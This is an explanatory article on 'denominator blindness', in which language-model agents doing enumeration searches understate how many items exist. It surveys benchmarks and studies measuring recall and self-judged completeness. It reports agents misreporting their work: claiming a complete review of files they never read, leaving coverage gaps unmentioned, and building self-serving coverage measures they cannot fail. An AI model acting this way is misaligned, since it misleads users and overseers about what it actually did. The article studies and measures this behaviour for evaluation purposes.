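# Denominator blindness: why language-model agents underestimate how many items exist when they enumerate from search results

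## What denominator blindness is

Denominator blindness is an error that language-model agents make when they judge how complete a search is. An agent here is a language model that works in steps and uses tools such as web search. The error occurs when a user asks for every item of some kind, such as all the articles in a publication's archive or every product in a category, and the agent finds only some of them, assumes there are no others, and reports the list as complete. Each entry may be correct, but the agent measures the list against too small a total. This is hard to notice for users who asked because they had no list of their own.

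In an enumeration task, an agent must list every item that meets a stated condition. The target population is all the items that meet the condition, including any the agent misses. Evaluators usually measure how complete a search was by its recall, which is the number of correct items found divided by the size of the target population. That size is the denominator.

### The measures, with an illustration

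In this invented example, 630 items meet the condition. An agent searches, lists 100 of them, and reports 100% coverage.

| Measure | Definition | In the illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | correct items listed ÷ all items listed | 100 ÷ 100 = 100% |
| Actual recall | correct items listed ÷ target population | 100 ÷ 630 = 15.9% |
| Claimed coverage | share of the population that the agent says it found | 100% |
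| Recall gap | claimed coverage − actual recall | 84.1 percentage points |
| Implied denominator | items listed ÷ claimed coverage | 100 ÷ 1.00 = 100 |

A reader can calculate the implied denominator from the agent's output alone, but needs an independent count of the population to calculate actual recall. This is why the error is easy to miss in ordinary use.

A short derivation ties the measures together. Write L for the number of items listed, p for precision, K for claimed coverage, R for actual recall, D for the implied denominator and N for the true one. The correct items number pL, so R = pL ÷ N. By definition D = L ÷ K, which makes L equal to KD. Substituting gives

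R ÷ K = p × (D ÷ N).

When every listed item is correct, p is 1, and actual recall divided by claimed coverage equals the implied denominator divided by the true denominator. In the illustration, both ratios are 0.159. The relation also holds when the agent claims only partial coverage. If it had reported 50% coverage for the same 100 items, its implied denominator would have been 200, and both ratios would have been 0.317.

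The recall gap measures how far a report misleads its reader about coverage, while the ratio measures how badly the agent misjudged the size of the population. An agent that claims 100% coverage with a recall of 80% has a gap of 20 points, and so does an agent that claims 25% with a recall of 5%. If neither list contains wrong or duplicate items, the first agent has estimated the total at four-fifths of its true size and the second at one-fifth.

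Wrong entries can also produce a recall gap. Suppose an agent lists 700 entries, of which only 350 are correct, and claims 100% recall. Its implied denominator is 700, more than the 630 items that exist, yet its recall is 55.6% and its recall gap is 44.4 points. The agent overestimated the total but still overstated its coverage, because half its entries are wrong. A recall gap is therefore not enough to diagnose denominator blindness, and the evaluator has to check precision as well.

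### Xie's definition and the Forage baseline

The term, as applied to agents, comes from Huaqing Xie, an independent researcher who develops an agent system called Forage. *Forage V2* (Xie, 2026) defines denominator blindness as a systematic tendency to "report high task completion against an underestimated total". It occurs in what Xie calls open-world tasks, which come without a boundary that marks completion, so the agent has to search for the items and the limits of the population at the same time. Xie also describes the error as a habit of reasoning, in which the agent conflates "everything I found" with "everything that exists". The first description is of a result and the second is of reasoning that can lead to it, but either can occur without the other.

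Xie's own evidence for the error is a measurement from Forage V1, the earlier version of the system. In experiments on an archive of government announcements and a collection of historical publications, a single agent reported 100% coverage when its actual recall was 15.9%. If its list contained no errors, the agent missed more than five items for each one it found.

*Forage V2* takes that figure from Xie's earlier report on V1, *Solving Denominator Blindness in Autonomous Agents via Co-Evolving Evaluation* (2026), and the project's web page, Forage, repeats it without adding detail. Neither later account names the model, gives the number of runs, or makes clear whether 15.9% is for one archive or both combined. Neither explains how Xie counted what the archives held, and the recall figure depends on that count. As reported there, the baseline shows that the error can happen and can be very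 large, but not how often agents make it.

Xie also claims that the error comes from asking one agent both to do the work and to grade it, not from poor prompting or a limitation of the model. On the project page, Xie adds that larger models and better prompts will not fix it. One baseline figure is not enough evidence for these claims. The newer experiments in *Forage V2* don't help, because every condition assigns the count to a second agent, so none repeats the single-agent run for comparison. It seems better to leave the cause out of the definition and treat it as an open question.

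Xie sometimes extends the term beyond lists. In an experiment on a mathematics problem, the "denominator" is the number of grading criteria, seven or eight, that the checking agent comes up with. Xie also applies the term to an observation, which the report credits to the AI company Anthropic, that agents praise their own mediocre work. Neither example involves a population that anyone could count. When the term is limited to enumeration tasks, an evaluator with a good count can show that the agent was wrong.

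### The older phrase, and denominator neglect

The phrase predates language models. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2002), in *The Denominator Blindness Effect*, used it for a mistake people make about accidents. In their experiment, 422 adults eligible for jury service considered how many accidents had occurred but seemed to overlook exposure, such as the scale of a firm's operations. So a large firm with many accidents could look more reckless than a small one with a worse record per journey. Xie does not cite this work.

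Psychologists call the broader pattern denominator neglect. In an article on reasoning about risk, Valerie Reyna traces it to interference between overlapping classes of events: the cases in the numerator are also part of the denominator, and people lose track of the larger class. An online entry on *denominator neglect* describes a common demonstration with two trays of marbles, one holding 100 and the other 10, in which people tend to rate a chance of 10 in 100 as better than a chance of 1 in 10. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* found that people perceived the same risk as 11 points higher when they read it as "x in 100" than as a percentage, and 13 points higher as "x in 1000". According to the paper, researchers usually attribute such differences to denominator neglect and the related ratio bias.

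In all these experiments, people have the denominator available but give it too little weight. The agent doesn't know the denominator. Its arithmetic is correct, but it divides 100 by 100 because it hasn't been told that 630 items exist. The two problems therefore need different remedies, despite their similar names. If Viscusi and Zeckhauser are right, telling a juror how many journeys a firm makes may change nothing, whereas an agent that learns the true total can report 15.9%.

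### Errors that resemble it

Low recall is a separate fault from denominator blindness. An agent that lists 100 of the 630 items and says it has probably found about a sixth of them has searched badly but estimated its recall accurately. Its recall gap is less than one percentage point.

Agents can also misreport how much of a task they completed, even when they were able to check. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files and used the logs to see which files had reached each agent's context, the text available to the model. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, at least one file never reached the context. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent still claimed a complete review. Smyth and colleagues call this overclaiming, and they test for it by checking whether the final response contradicts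 evidence in the agent's own context, which does not require guessing at intent.

The files in that experiment were in the agent's workspace, where it could have counted them. A web search doesn't provide a complete list of items to count. When an agent has denominator blindness, its log may contain only reasonable queries and 100 correct items, and an evaluator can show that its claim of completeness is false only by checking it against an independent count. If the same agent had opened three of forty result pages and claimed to have read them all, it would have been overclaiming. The two errors can occur together, and an evaluator who reads only the final answer will struggle to tell them apart.

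An agent may also return an incomplete list without mentioning coverage. Smyth and colleagues call this an omission and count it separately from explicit overclaims and from admissions, in which the agent discloses the gap. Admissions made up 19.6% of the incomplete runs. Whether an evaluator penalizes omissions can change the ranking of models. Among incomplete runs, Grok-4.6 explicitly claimed completeness in 9.8% and Claude Opus 5 in 59.0%, so Grok-4.6 looks far more honest if only overclaims count. But Grok-4.6 left the gap unmentioned in another 65.9%, and Opus 5 in none, so counting omissions too raises Grok-4.6 to 75.7% and reverses the order.

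When a user asks for every item and an agent returns a list without saying how complete it is, the user will probably assume the list is complete. Strictly speaking, the agent has claimed no coverage and implied no denominator. Scoring such a list as a claim of 100% coverage is still defensible if the evaluator reports these cases separately from explicit claims.

An agent may also return a short list simply because it ran out of steps or searches. In Xie's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used up its allowance of 15 steps in nearly every round when it started without notes from earlier runs. An agent that stops there and says so has made no error about the population. If it instead treats the items it has collected as the total and reports that it found 100% of them, the limit explains the low recall but not the false claim. The log shows whether the agent still had searches available when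 it stopped. Smyth and colleagues cite earlier work which found that agents may leave part of their allowance unused, and a confident early stop is better evidence of a misjudged total than a stop at the limit.

Invented items, duplicates and items that fail the condition are precision errors. They inflate coverage by raising the numerator. In one of Xie's Sonnet runs, a collection of graphics-card records showed 89% coverage until the checking agent noticed that 88.1% of the records had a date where the product name should have been. It then put the true coverage at 33.9%. An agent can make such errors even when it has a good idea of how many products exist.

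Xie distinguishes another error, self-serving evaluation, in which the agent builds a measure it cannot fail. For example, it might set the total to the larger of its own estimate and the number of items collected. Once it has collected more items than it estimated, its calculated coverage is 100%, however many items exist. The final report looks the same as one produced by denominator blindness, with the same recall gap, and only the agent's code or working would reveal the difference. Illusory completion, in which a search agent treats a question as settled before checking all its conditions, is related to both errors but can occur when there is no population to count.

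### Hedges, lucky lists and overestimates

An agent that reports "I found 100, there may be more" states neither a share nor a total, so it falls outside Xie's definition, and that exclusion seems right. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), a study of how the wording of tool output misleads agents, makes the same distinction in its grading rules. They allow an answer to say that the agent "found 20", but not to treat that number as a total for the whole archive.

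A caveat that a list of 100 items may be incomplete is true whether 101 items exist or 6,300, so an agent that adds it to every list gives the user no information about this one. Slightly stronger wording implies a denominator. "There may be a few more" implies that the total is not far above 100, and "this is most of them" implies that it is below 200. If 630 items exist, both sentences underestimate the total, even though neither states a percentage.

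An agent that finds all 630 items and reports 100% is harder to classify. Its recall gap is zero and its implied denominator is exact, so the measures show no error. Yet it may have had no grounds for the claim. Like the agent in the illustration, it may have assumed that its finds were the whole population, and been right only because its searches could exhaust that population. In that case, it fits only one of Xie's two wordings, because it conflated what it found with what exists but did not underestimate anything.

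The result-based wording is better for a single task because an evaluator can check it, whereas the habit shows up only over many tasks. If an agent claims 100% every time while its actual recall ranges from 16% on one population to 100% on another, it is not estimating the total at all, and its correct claims deserve no more trust than its false ones. An agent can also overestimate the total. If it finds all 630 items but reports 50%, its implied denominator is 1,260, and it will send its user looking for 630 items that do not exist.

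The definition covers only underestimated totals, so it excludes overestimates of that sort. If the agent in the illustration had listed its 100 correct items and guessed that 1,000 existed, it would have claimed 10% recall and had a recall gap of minus 5.9 points. Such errors do occur. When Xie had agents catalogue Nvidia's desktop graphics cards from 1990 to 2024, Claude Opus 4.6 put the total between 265 and 303 across six runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, starting without earlier notes, put it between 320 and 411. Xie blames poor removal of duplicates. These totals came from a separate checking agent, so they do not directly contradict Xie's claim about agents that grade themselves. They do show that a language model can overestimate a total, and whether agents "systematically" guess low should be measured for each kind of task.

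Xie calls Sonnet's figures overestimates but also says the cards have no single true total, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a rebadged card or a memory variant is a separate product. These claims are consistent only if "overestimate" means a count higher than Opus's. An agent's total can be wrong in a stronger sense only once someone has defined what counts as one item. The Opus runs used different definitions, and their totals differed by about 14%. Ambiguity on that scale can change a recall figure by several points, but not from 15.9% to 100%.

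## Measuring recall against a known list

Measuring actual recall requires an independent count of the items that exist. This count usually comes from a gold list, which the evaluator treats as complete. People can compile a gold list by hand, copy it from an official register or database, take it from a collection with fixed membership, or merge lists from several systems. Any of these methods can miss items, and the evaluator then divides by too small a total, just as the agent does.

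### Lists compiled by hand

*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang et al., 2025) contains 200 requests drawn from real users' queries, half in English and half in Chinese. Annotators searched the web for a complete answer to each. The answers are tables with one row per item and one column per fact about it. One 533-row table lists every concert on Taylor Swift's tours from January 2010 to May 2025. In a timing study on half the tasks, people spent an average of 2.33 hours and consulted an average of 44 web pages per table.

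Someone working alone rarely gets such a table right. Wong and colleagues gave 20 of the tasks to ten more people, who could use any tool, including AI assistants, and stopped only when they felt confident their answers were complete. Four out of five tables still contained at least one error. According to the same paper, several people who repeat the searches and cross-check each other can reach nearly 100%.

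In *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox*, Wu, Wen and colleagues (2026) doubt that figure. They argue that annotators who don't know a subject tend to overlook the same things, so cross-checking their lists can leave shared gaps undetected. In their example, annotators looked into whether the virtual singer KAF had ever hosted a radio show. One concluded that she hadn't, a second found a short series, and a later audit turned up several series with many more episodes. This is a single case, and Wu and colleagues don't estimate how many rows are missing from the WideSearch tables.

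Wong and colleagues also compared their automatic scores with experts' scores for the same answers, and revised any task where agreement was below 95%. This comparison finds faults in the scoring, but it reveals a row missing from the gold table only if the expert looks beyond that table.

To see how an incomplete gold list affects the measures, suppose 630 items exist but the evaluator's list has only 500 of them. Two agents each find 490 of the 500. Agent A also finds 110 valid items that the evaluator missed, and agent B finds none of those.

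| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Items listed, all valid | 600 | 490 |
| Measured recall | 490 ÷ 500 = 98% | 490 ÷ 500 = 98% |
| Actual recall | 600 ÷ 630 = 95.2% | 490 ÷ 630 = 77.8% |
| Measured precision | 490 ÷ 600 = 81.7% | 490 ÷ 490 = 100% |
| Actual precision | 100% | 100% |

The evaluator will prefer agent B, even though it found fewer items. Wu and colleagues call this the evaluation paradox, in which an agent that outperforms the annotators looks like one that invents items. The incomplete list also understates denominator blindness. If agent B claims 100% coverage, its measured recall gap is 2 percentage points, but its real gap is 22.2 points.

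Measured precision falls whenever an agent finds valid items that the gold list lacks. The effect on recall depends on which items are missing. If the omissions were random, an agent's recall on the 500 listed items would be a good estimate of its recall on all 630. But annotators are more likely to miss obscure items, which agents probably miss too, so measured recall will usually be too high.

Gaps can also spread from one benchmark to another. Lan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) made 135 of the 220 questions in *DeepWideSearch* from WideSearch tasks, replacing the named subject with a puzzle that the agent must solve first. They reused the original tables, so any row missing from those may also be missing from the new benchmark.

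### Registers, databases and closed collections

An evaluator can avoid much of this work by letting an official source define the answer. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee et al., 2026) does this in many of its 900 questions. In one, the agent must list all countries with one to two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunization rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023, leaving out countries without an immunization figure for that year. Three reviewers researched each question without seeing the proposed answer, and the team settled any disagreements and dropped ambiguous questions.

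The resulting list can be exact, but only for countries that meet the conditions in the World Bank's data. A user who wants every country that meets them is asking about a larger population, so recall against the database may overstate recall for that population.

In Xie's Forage, the checking agent looks for outside counts in sitemaps (websites' own lists of their pages), database totals and archive indexes. These sources count records, which may not match the items the user wants. The denominator will be too small if a sitemap omits old pages, and too large if it lists the same article under two addresses. In the second case, an agent that found every article will appear to have missed some.

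Registers also lag behind events. In *Hunt Globally*, Vinogradov, Vinogradova and colleagues (2026) tested agents that search for drugs in development, many of them announced only in local-language news outside the United States. They report that commercial drug databases are not updated in real time, and that companies often disclose little about early programs to protect their intellectual property. A gold list from such a database would be least complete where investors most want a thorough search.

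Closed collections, whose membership is fixed, are easier to count. *Ko-WideSearch* (Jeong, 2026) uses Korean sources and asks only about closed collections, such as a television season, a sports league or an election. One agent compiles each table from the web, and a second lists the members from the question alone. Jeong keeps the task only if the two lists largely agree. A native speaker then checks a sample.

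Two agents with the same tools can miss the same member, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources. The risk is greater when one model gives both answers, as in *WIDESEEK-R1* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which describes 20,000 automatically generated training tasks. Gemini 3 Pro answered each question twice, and the team kept the tasks on which the two answers agreed to at least 90%. If Gemini consistently misses an item, both answers will omit it, and a model trained on the result will lose reward for finding it.

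Such filters also determine which tasks remain. Agents are unlikely to misjudge the size of a set that two of them can list almost identically, so high recall on these tasks is weak evidence about recall in open categories, such as semiconductor suppliers, where two experts might disagree about which companies belong.

### Pooling

When nobody has a list, an evaluator can merge the results of several systems, remove duplicates and wrong entries, and treat what is left as the population. A system's relative recall is the share of this pool that it found.

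Suppose three agents find 100, 80 and 60 valid items, and their merged list has 150. The first agent's relative recall is 100 ÷ 150, or 66.7%. If 630 items exist, its actual recall is 15.9%. If a fourth agent then adds 50 items that none of the others found, the merged list grows to 200 and the first agent's relative recall falls to 50%, though its own list has not changed.

A pool of valid, distinct items can't be larger than the population, so a contributing agent's relative recall is never lower than its actual recall. The gap depends on how many items every system missed, and systems that share a search engine are likely to miss many of the same ones. If an agent did not contribute to the pool, any items it finds outside the pool count as errors unless someone checks them.

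A pool is more useful for disproving an agent's coverage claim than for confirming it. If an agent claims 100% coverage and its relative recall is 66.7%, its recall gap is at least 33.3 points, however many items exist. A relative recall of 100% shows only that the other systems found nothing the agent missed, so the claim could still be wrong.

### What counts as one item

Even after a perfect search, the total depends on what the evaluator decides to count. Suppose a company has made ten designs of portable speaker. Four come in two sizes, and two others later went back on sale under new names. A retail database lists all of these, plus three duplicate records. An agent lists each design once.

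| What counts as an item | Total | Recall of the agent's list |
|---|---|---|
| Each design | 10 | 100% |
| Each design in each size | 14 | 71.4% |
| The same, plus each renamed product | 16 | 62.5% |
| Each database record | 19 | 52.6% |

The list is the same in every row. If the agent claims 100% coverage and the evaluator counts database records, the recall gap is 47.4 points only because they counted different things. Under the first rule, an agent that copies all 19 records has nine surplus entries and a precision of 52.6%. The evaluator therefore needs to state the counting rule in the request. Otherwise, disagreements about what to count, like the one over Nvidia's graphics cards in Xie's experiments, can be mistaken for errors about the total.

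Wong and colleagues clearly define what counts as an item in their request for Taylor Swift's concerts. They ask for each show on its own line and forbid date ranges, so three nights at one stadium count as three items. Without that instruction, an agent could reasonably give one line per city and score much lower on recall.

Some rules multiply the number of rows a complete list needs. One of Jeong's tasks asks who won in each of Korea's 17 metropolitan provinces in two rounds of local elections, which makes 34 rows. An agent that covers only the later round includes every province but returns only half the rows.

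Drug searches have a different problem with names, because the same drug may appear under a development code, a brand name and several transliterations. Vinogradov and colleagues use a model with web search to look up a drug's aliases before it checks whether a list includes that drug. If an evaluator doesn't merge the aliases in a pool, the denominator is too large and every agent's recall is too low.

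### Scores for items and scores for whole lists

The benchmarks differ in what they count as success, so their headline figures are hard to compare.

| Study | Tasks | Size of the answer | Best result in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 200 tables | on average 939 cells in English, 2,001 in Chinese | 5.1% of tables entirely correct |
| Lan and colleagues | 220 tables | on average 414 cells | 2.39% of tables entirely correct |
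| Gupta and colleagues | 900 questions | a single answer or a set | 66.1% of answers entirely correct |
| Jeong | 228 tables | 8 to 46 rows | 19.3% of tables entirely correct |
| Vinogradov and colleagues | 22 queries | unknown; one matching drug identified for each | that drug found for 73% of queries |
| Wu and colleagues | listing tasks in four tiers, three of them tested | one target hidden in a long list | 47.5% of medium tasks solved within four attempts |

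The share of lists an agent gets entirely right can be very low even when it finds almost every item. If the agent gets each item right with probability q, and its errors are independent, it gets a list of n items entirely right with probability qⁿ. At 98% per item, it gets a list of 50 entirely right about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). For the 533 concerts, the chance would be about 2 in 100,000, and the agent would need about 99.87% accuracy per concert to have an even chance.

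The system with the best whole-table score in WideSearch, a team of agents running OpenAI's o3 model, found 54.5% of the cells on average and completed 5.1% of the tables. All but two of the 200 tables contain at least 100 cells, so if errors were independent, it would have had practically no chance of completing any of those. The errors must therefore cluster, with some tables entirely right and many others badly incomplete.

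One likely reason is that some answers are on a single web page. Jeong labeled the tables that an agent could copy from one page. GPT-5.5's score for whole rows was 75.1 on those tables and 50.8 on the rest, though the single-page tables are also all in the easiest tier.

Repeated attempts help a model find individual items much more than they help it complete whole lists. Wong and colleagues ran Kimi K2 up to 128 times on each task. Its best F1 score for cells rose to nearly 80, but the share of tables it completed at least once stayed below 20%. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR ÷ (P + R), so it is high only when both are high. A user would not get the full benefit of these repeated attempts, because identifying the best one requires the gold table.

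### What WideSearch found, and the 5.1% figure

In *Forage V2*, Xie cites WideSearch as evidence of denominator blindness at scale, writing that agents achieve "only 5.1% actual coverage while self-reporting high confidence". WideSearch supports neither the claim about coverage nor the claim about confidence.

The 5.1% is the share of tables that the o3 system got entirely right. An agent scores zero on this measure if it finds 532 of the 533 concerts, or if it finds them all but gets one venue wrong. The same system's recall was 36.1% for rows, where every cell has to be correct, and 54.5% for cells. Its coverage of the items must have been at least as high as its cell recall, because Wong and colleagues credit a cell only after matching its row to one in the gold table. Coverage was therefore more than ten times the figure Xie gives.

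Wong and colleagues also did not record how confident the agents were or how much of each list they claimed to have found. In one of their published examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave up on a table of African growth rates and told the user that it could not retrieve the figures for every country.

Recall was lower than precision for every system, which suggests that agents' lists were typically too short. If an agent had claimed 100% coverage, its implied denominator divided by the true one would equal recall divided by precision. For the o3 system, that ratio is a little over 80% for both cells (54.5 ÷ 67.2) and rows (36.1 ÷ 43.7). For DeepSeek-R1, working alone on the Chinese tasks, it is 54%. These ratios are rough because they use averages across many tables, but they suggest a smaller shortfall than in Xie's baseline, where the agent found under a sixth of the items.

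The scores are also out of date. The conference version of *WideSearch* (Wong, 2026) reports a higher best whole-table rate, 7%. By August 11, 2026, OpenRouter (2026), a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, listed GPT-5.6 Sol with a cell F1 score of 84.0% on the benchmark, compared with the best average of 62.2% in the 2025 paper. The model used Perplexity's search tool and up to 25 turns. People working alone had scored 82.4% on their 20 tasks, so the best agent now roughly matches one person. But cell scores have been a poor guide to whole tables, and a user who needs every row can't infer from 84.0% how often the agent will supply them all.

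Small models have improved too. Xu and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model for this kind of search, and it reached 40.0%, about the same as DeepSeek-R1, which is nearly 170 times as large.

### Results on shorter and better-defined lists

Agents did much better on DeepSearchQA, where the answer is often short and sometimes a single name. In the first published results, from early 2026, Google's Gemini Deep Research agent had an F1 score of 81.9 and got 66.1% of answers entirely right. Gupta and colleagues sort the failures into three groups. The agent found nothing correct in 10.0% of cases, found every item but added wrong ones in 10.3%, and found only some of the items in 13.7%. The last group is the only one in which it could have mistaken a partial list for a complete one.

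Gupta and colleagues attribute some of these failures to stopping too early, but they scored only the final answer, so the scores don't show whether an agent stopped because its list seemed complete or because it ran out of ways to search. When they allowed eight attempts per question, the share of entirely correct answers rose from 67.2% to 85.7%, which suggests that the agent could reach many of the items it missed the first time. In a later comparison of four models, dated August 14, 2026, Claude Opus 5 led on DeepSearchQA with 77.0% accuracy, but that figure may not measure the same thing as either of the earlier scores.

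Finding the items on Ko-WideSearch is nearly a solved problem. GPT-5.5 scored 92.8 for identifying the members of each set, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 94.6. But GPT-5.5 scored 53.7 for complete rows and got only 19.3% of tables entirely right. Jeong calls the membership score "Item-F1", but WideSearch uses that name for its score for cells, so the 92.8 on Ko-WideSearch and the 84.0 on WideSearch measure different abilities.

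In a separate run on Ko-WideSearch, GPT-5.5 had a precision of 85 and a recall of 86 for set members, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had 71 for both. Nearly equal precision and recall mean that the lists were about the right length on average. These results show no sign of the short lists found in WideSearch, perhaps because the size of a closed set is often known. An agent that knows how many teams play in a league can tell when its list is missing some.

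Extra searching did not explain the better scores. Qwen3.6-35B made 66 tool calls per table and ranked near the bottom, while GPT-5.5 made 33. Jeong also found that scores for complete rows were about the same on large sets as on small ones.

### Testing recall with one known item

Evaluators can also measure recall without a full list. Vinogradov and colleagues start from a drug they already know and write a query that it satisfies, leaving out its name and other obvious clues. Dozens of other drugs may also match, but the evaluator checks only whether the agent's list includes the known one. The agent's recall is the share of queries for which it does.

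As with a random gold list, recall on the known drugs estimates recall on all matching drugs if the known drugs are a fair sample, but here they are not. The team chose drugs that get little coverage in English, which should make the estimate too low. But they found those drugs by having two commercial research agents search local news sources, so a drug that neither agent could find had no chance of becoming a test item.

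The sample is also small. Bioptic Agent, the best system, found about 16 of the 22 drugs (73% recall), and the runner-up, Gemini 3.1 Deep Think, found 14. The 95% confidence interval for 16 out of 22 is about 52% to 87%. Bioptic Agent has a larger lead in F1, 79.7 against 59.2, but this comes mostly from precision, which another model judged. Experts agreed with 88% of the matches that this model approved. The study comes from Bioptic, which makes the winning agent.

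Wu and colleagues hide the known item more thoroughly by using a hash function, which turns any text into a string of characters that nobody can feasibly turn back into the original. A task might ask which of Google's models on the website Hugging Face has a name with a given hash. No search engine can look up a name from its hash, so the agent has to collect the names and test them one by one.

If an agent checks T of N names at random, it finds a single target with probability T ÷ N, which is also its recall. With k targets, the chance of finding them all is approximately (T ÷ N)ᵏ when k is small. An agent that checks half the list will find a single target half the time, but if there are four targets, it will find them all only about 6% of the time.

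For tasks with one target, the success rate is a rough lower limit on average coverage, because an agent can find the right item and still fail, for example by miscalculating the hash. In single attempts, GPT-5 succeeded on 27.5% of the medium tasks, which combine seven lists, and on 20.0% of the hardest. Given four attempts, it solved 47.5% of the medium tasks and 20.0% of the hardest. Gemini 3 Pro solved 30.0% and 6.7% in four attempts, and none of the other seven models solved more than 17.9% of the medium tasks.

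These hash tasks avoid the problem of incomplete gold lists, but they also remove the conditions for denominator blindness. An agent that has checked every name it found without a match knows that something is missing, whereas an ordinary request for every item gives it no such signal. The tasks therefore test whether an agent can search a long list thoroughly, but not whether it would know when to stop.

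### Which benchmarks record claims of completeness

None of the benchmarks above records what agents claim about their own coverage, so an evaluator can't use them to calculate a recall gap. The SeekerGym benchmark, which tests how well agents judge their own completeness, does record these claims.

The scoring can treat honest and misleading answers alike. Under the rules of Wong and colleagues, an answer without a valid table scores zero, so Gemini's admission about the African growth rates scored no higher than a table of invented figures would have. Gupta and colleagues describe a similar case among the failed DeepSearchQA answers, in which GPT-5 Pro responded that the data was in a spreadsheet it could not open.

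An evaluator could add the missing measurement by asking each agent to estimate the total number of items when it submits its list. In WideSearch and Ko-WideSearch, the evaluator could then compare that estimate with the number of items in the gold table. The estimate would be less informative in the drug searches, because nobody knows how many drugs match.

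## How well agents judge their own completeness

To test how well an agent judges its own completeness, an evaluator needs the agent's estimate, a known total to check it against, and a score that shows both the size and direction of the error. Suppose two agents have each found half the items. One estimates that it has found 70% and is likely to stop too soon, while the other estimates 30% and may keep searching after it has found everything. Their errors cancel out if the evaluator averages them with their signs, and averaging them without signs hides whether the agents tend to overestimate or underestimate.

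### Documents as closed populations

*SeekerGym* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) treats each document as a closed collection of passages, so the number of items to find is known. It uses 120 Wikipedia articles, averaging 46 passages each, and 80 surveys of machine-learning research, averaging 103. An agent receives the document's abstract and has to find the passages with a search tool, which returns any passage close enough in meaning to the query. The agent can make up to 100 queries, and its recall is the share of the passages it has retrieved by the end.

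The best models found 42.5% of the passages in the Wikipedia articles and 29.2% in the surveys. They did better when the team told them how many passages the article had and showed them an outline with the gaps marked. Qwen3-235B's recall on Wikipedia rose from 41.0% to 57.6%. So agents can use a denominator when they have one, although the outline also showed them where to look.

Kim and colleagues tested self-judgment separately, using search states they prepared in advance. For each document, they drew random sets of passages, ranging from almost none of the document to all of it. Each model was given the topic, the abstract, the passages and the number of passages, and estimated what share of the document it had, from 0 to 1. The test used 595 states for Wikipedia and 578 for the surveys. Every model judged the same material, and the states covered the full range of completeness. The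 agents' own searches would not cover that range, because agents tend to find the easy passages first and then stall.

Since the model can count the passages it has, its completeness estimate implies a total. If it has 10 passages from a 46-passage article and answers 0.5, the implied total is 20, less than half the true number, and its completeness estimate is 28 percentage points too high.

### How accurate the estimates were

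Four of the six models had a negative R² on both sets of documents, which means their estimates had a larger total squared error than they would have had by ignoring the passages and always guessing the average completeness. R² equals 1 minus the ratio of the model's total squared error to that of this baseline, so it is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for a model exactly as accurate as the baseline.

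| Model | R², Wikipedia | R², surveys | Pattern of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b | 0.43 | 0.45 | among the closest to the true share |
| GPT-oss-20b | 0.08 | 0.04 | among the closest to the true share |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.13 | −0.21 | rarely reports near-completion, even when it has almost everything |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | −0.38 | −0.35 | too high when it has very little, like the other five |
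| Qwen3-235B | −0.53 | −0.43 | too high in the middle of the range, accurate near the end |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | −1.55 | −1.41 | often reports near-completion when it has very little |

The prepared states are spread almost evenly between 0 and 100% complete, so R² can be converted into a rough typical error. On Wikipedia, that error is about 22 percentage points for GPT-oss-120b and 46 for Gemini-2.0-Flash.

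Models that found more passages were not necessarily better at judging completeness. Gemini-2.0-Flash found the most passages in the surveys but gave the worst estimates, and GPT-oss-20b found more of the Wikipedia passages than GPT-oss-120b but was worse at judging completeness. Kim and colleagues write that larger reasoning models needed the least correction. That fits GPT-oss-120b, but Qwen3-235B, the largest open model in the test, did worse than GPT-4o-mini, a small model that does not reason before answering.

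All six models tended to overestimate completeness when the true figure was near zero. Some of this is unavoidable because an estimate can't go below zero. Someone who always guessed 50% would also be too high at the start and too low at the end. But the models also tended to overestimate in the middle of the range, which is better evidence of bias because errors there can go in either direction. The limit at zero also doesn't explain why Gemini-2.0-Flash so often reported being nearly finished when it had found very little.

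These results apply only loosely to enumeration tasks. To estimate how many passages of an article are missing, a model has to guess the article's length and how the team divided it, but a list of companies or products has no such length to guess. The team also left out topics such as hurricanes and US highways, where articles follow nearly identical layouts, so the test excludes cases in which a model could work out the total from a template.

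The prepared states differ from real searches in ways that could make the task easier or harder. A random third of an article usually includes something from most of its sections, so a reader can see the gaps. Gaps are harder to see in an agent's own searches, which may return one part of the topic in detail and nothing from the rest. Being asked also reminds the model that something may be missing, so an agent that gives a sensible estimate when asked might still call its list complete when nobody asks. The task could be harder than a real search because the model doesn't see any queries, so it can't notice that the last ten returned nothing new.

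### From estimates to a stopping rule

Kim and colleagues allow for these errors with conformal prediction, which puts an interval around a model's next estimate based on how far off it was in earlier cases. They set aside half the states, ask the model about each one, and sort the errors by size, ignoring direction. With 297 Wikipedia states and a target of 90%, the 269th smallest error becomes the half-width, the distance from the estimate to either end of the interval. If new states come from the same mix as the ones set aside, the interval will contain the true completeness at least 90% of the time. This holds however bad the estimates are, because worse estimates make the interval wider.

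The half-widths on Wikipedia ran from 0.378 for GPT-oss-120b to 0.742 for Gemini-2.0-Flash. Always guessing 50% would give a half-width of about 0.45 if completeness were spread evenly between 0 and 1, because the guess would be within 0.45 of the truth 90% of the time. GPT-oss-20b roughly matches that at 0.462, and the four models with a negative R² do worse. Only GPT-oss-120b gives the user a clearly narrower interval than always guessing 50%.

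The proposed stopping rule ends the search when the bottom of the interval reaches a target. Write ĉ for the estimate, q for the half-width and δ for the target. The agent stops when

ĉ − q ≥ δ.

Since ĉ can't exceed 1, the rule can't be satisfied if δ is greater than 1 − q. With the best Wikipedia half-width, 0.38, the rule can certify at most 62% completeness, and only if the agent reports that it has found everything. The maximum is 63% for the surveys and 26% for Gemini-2.0-Flash on Wikipedia. If a user sets a target of 90%, every search will run until its budget is gone. Certifying 95% would require a half-width of 0.05 or less.

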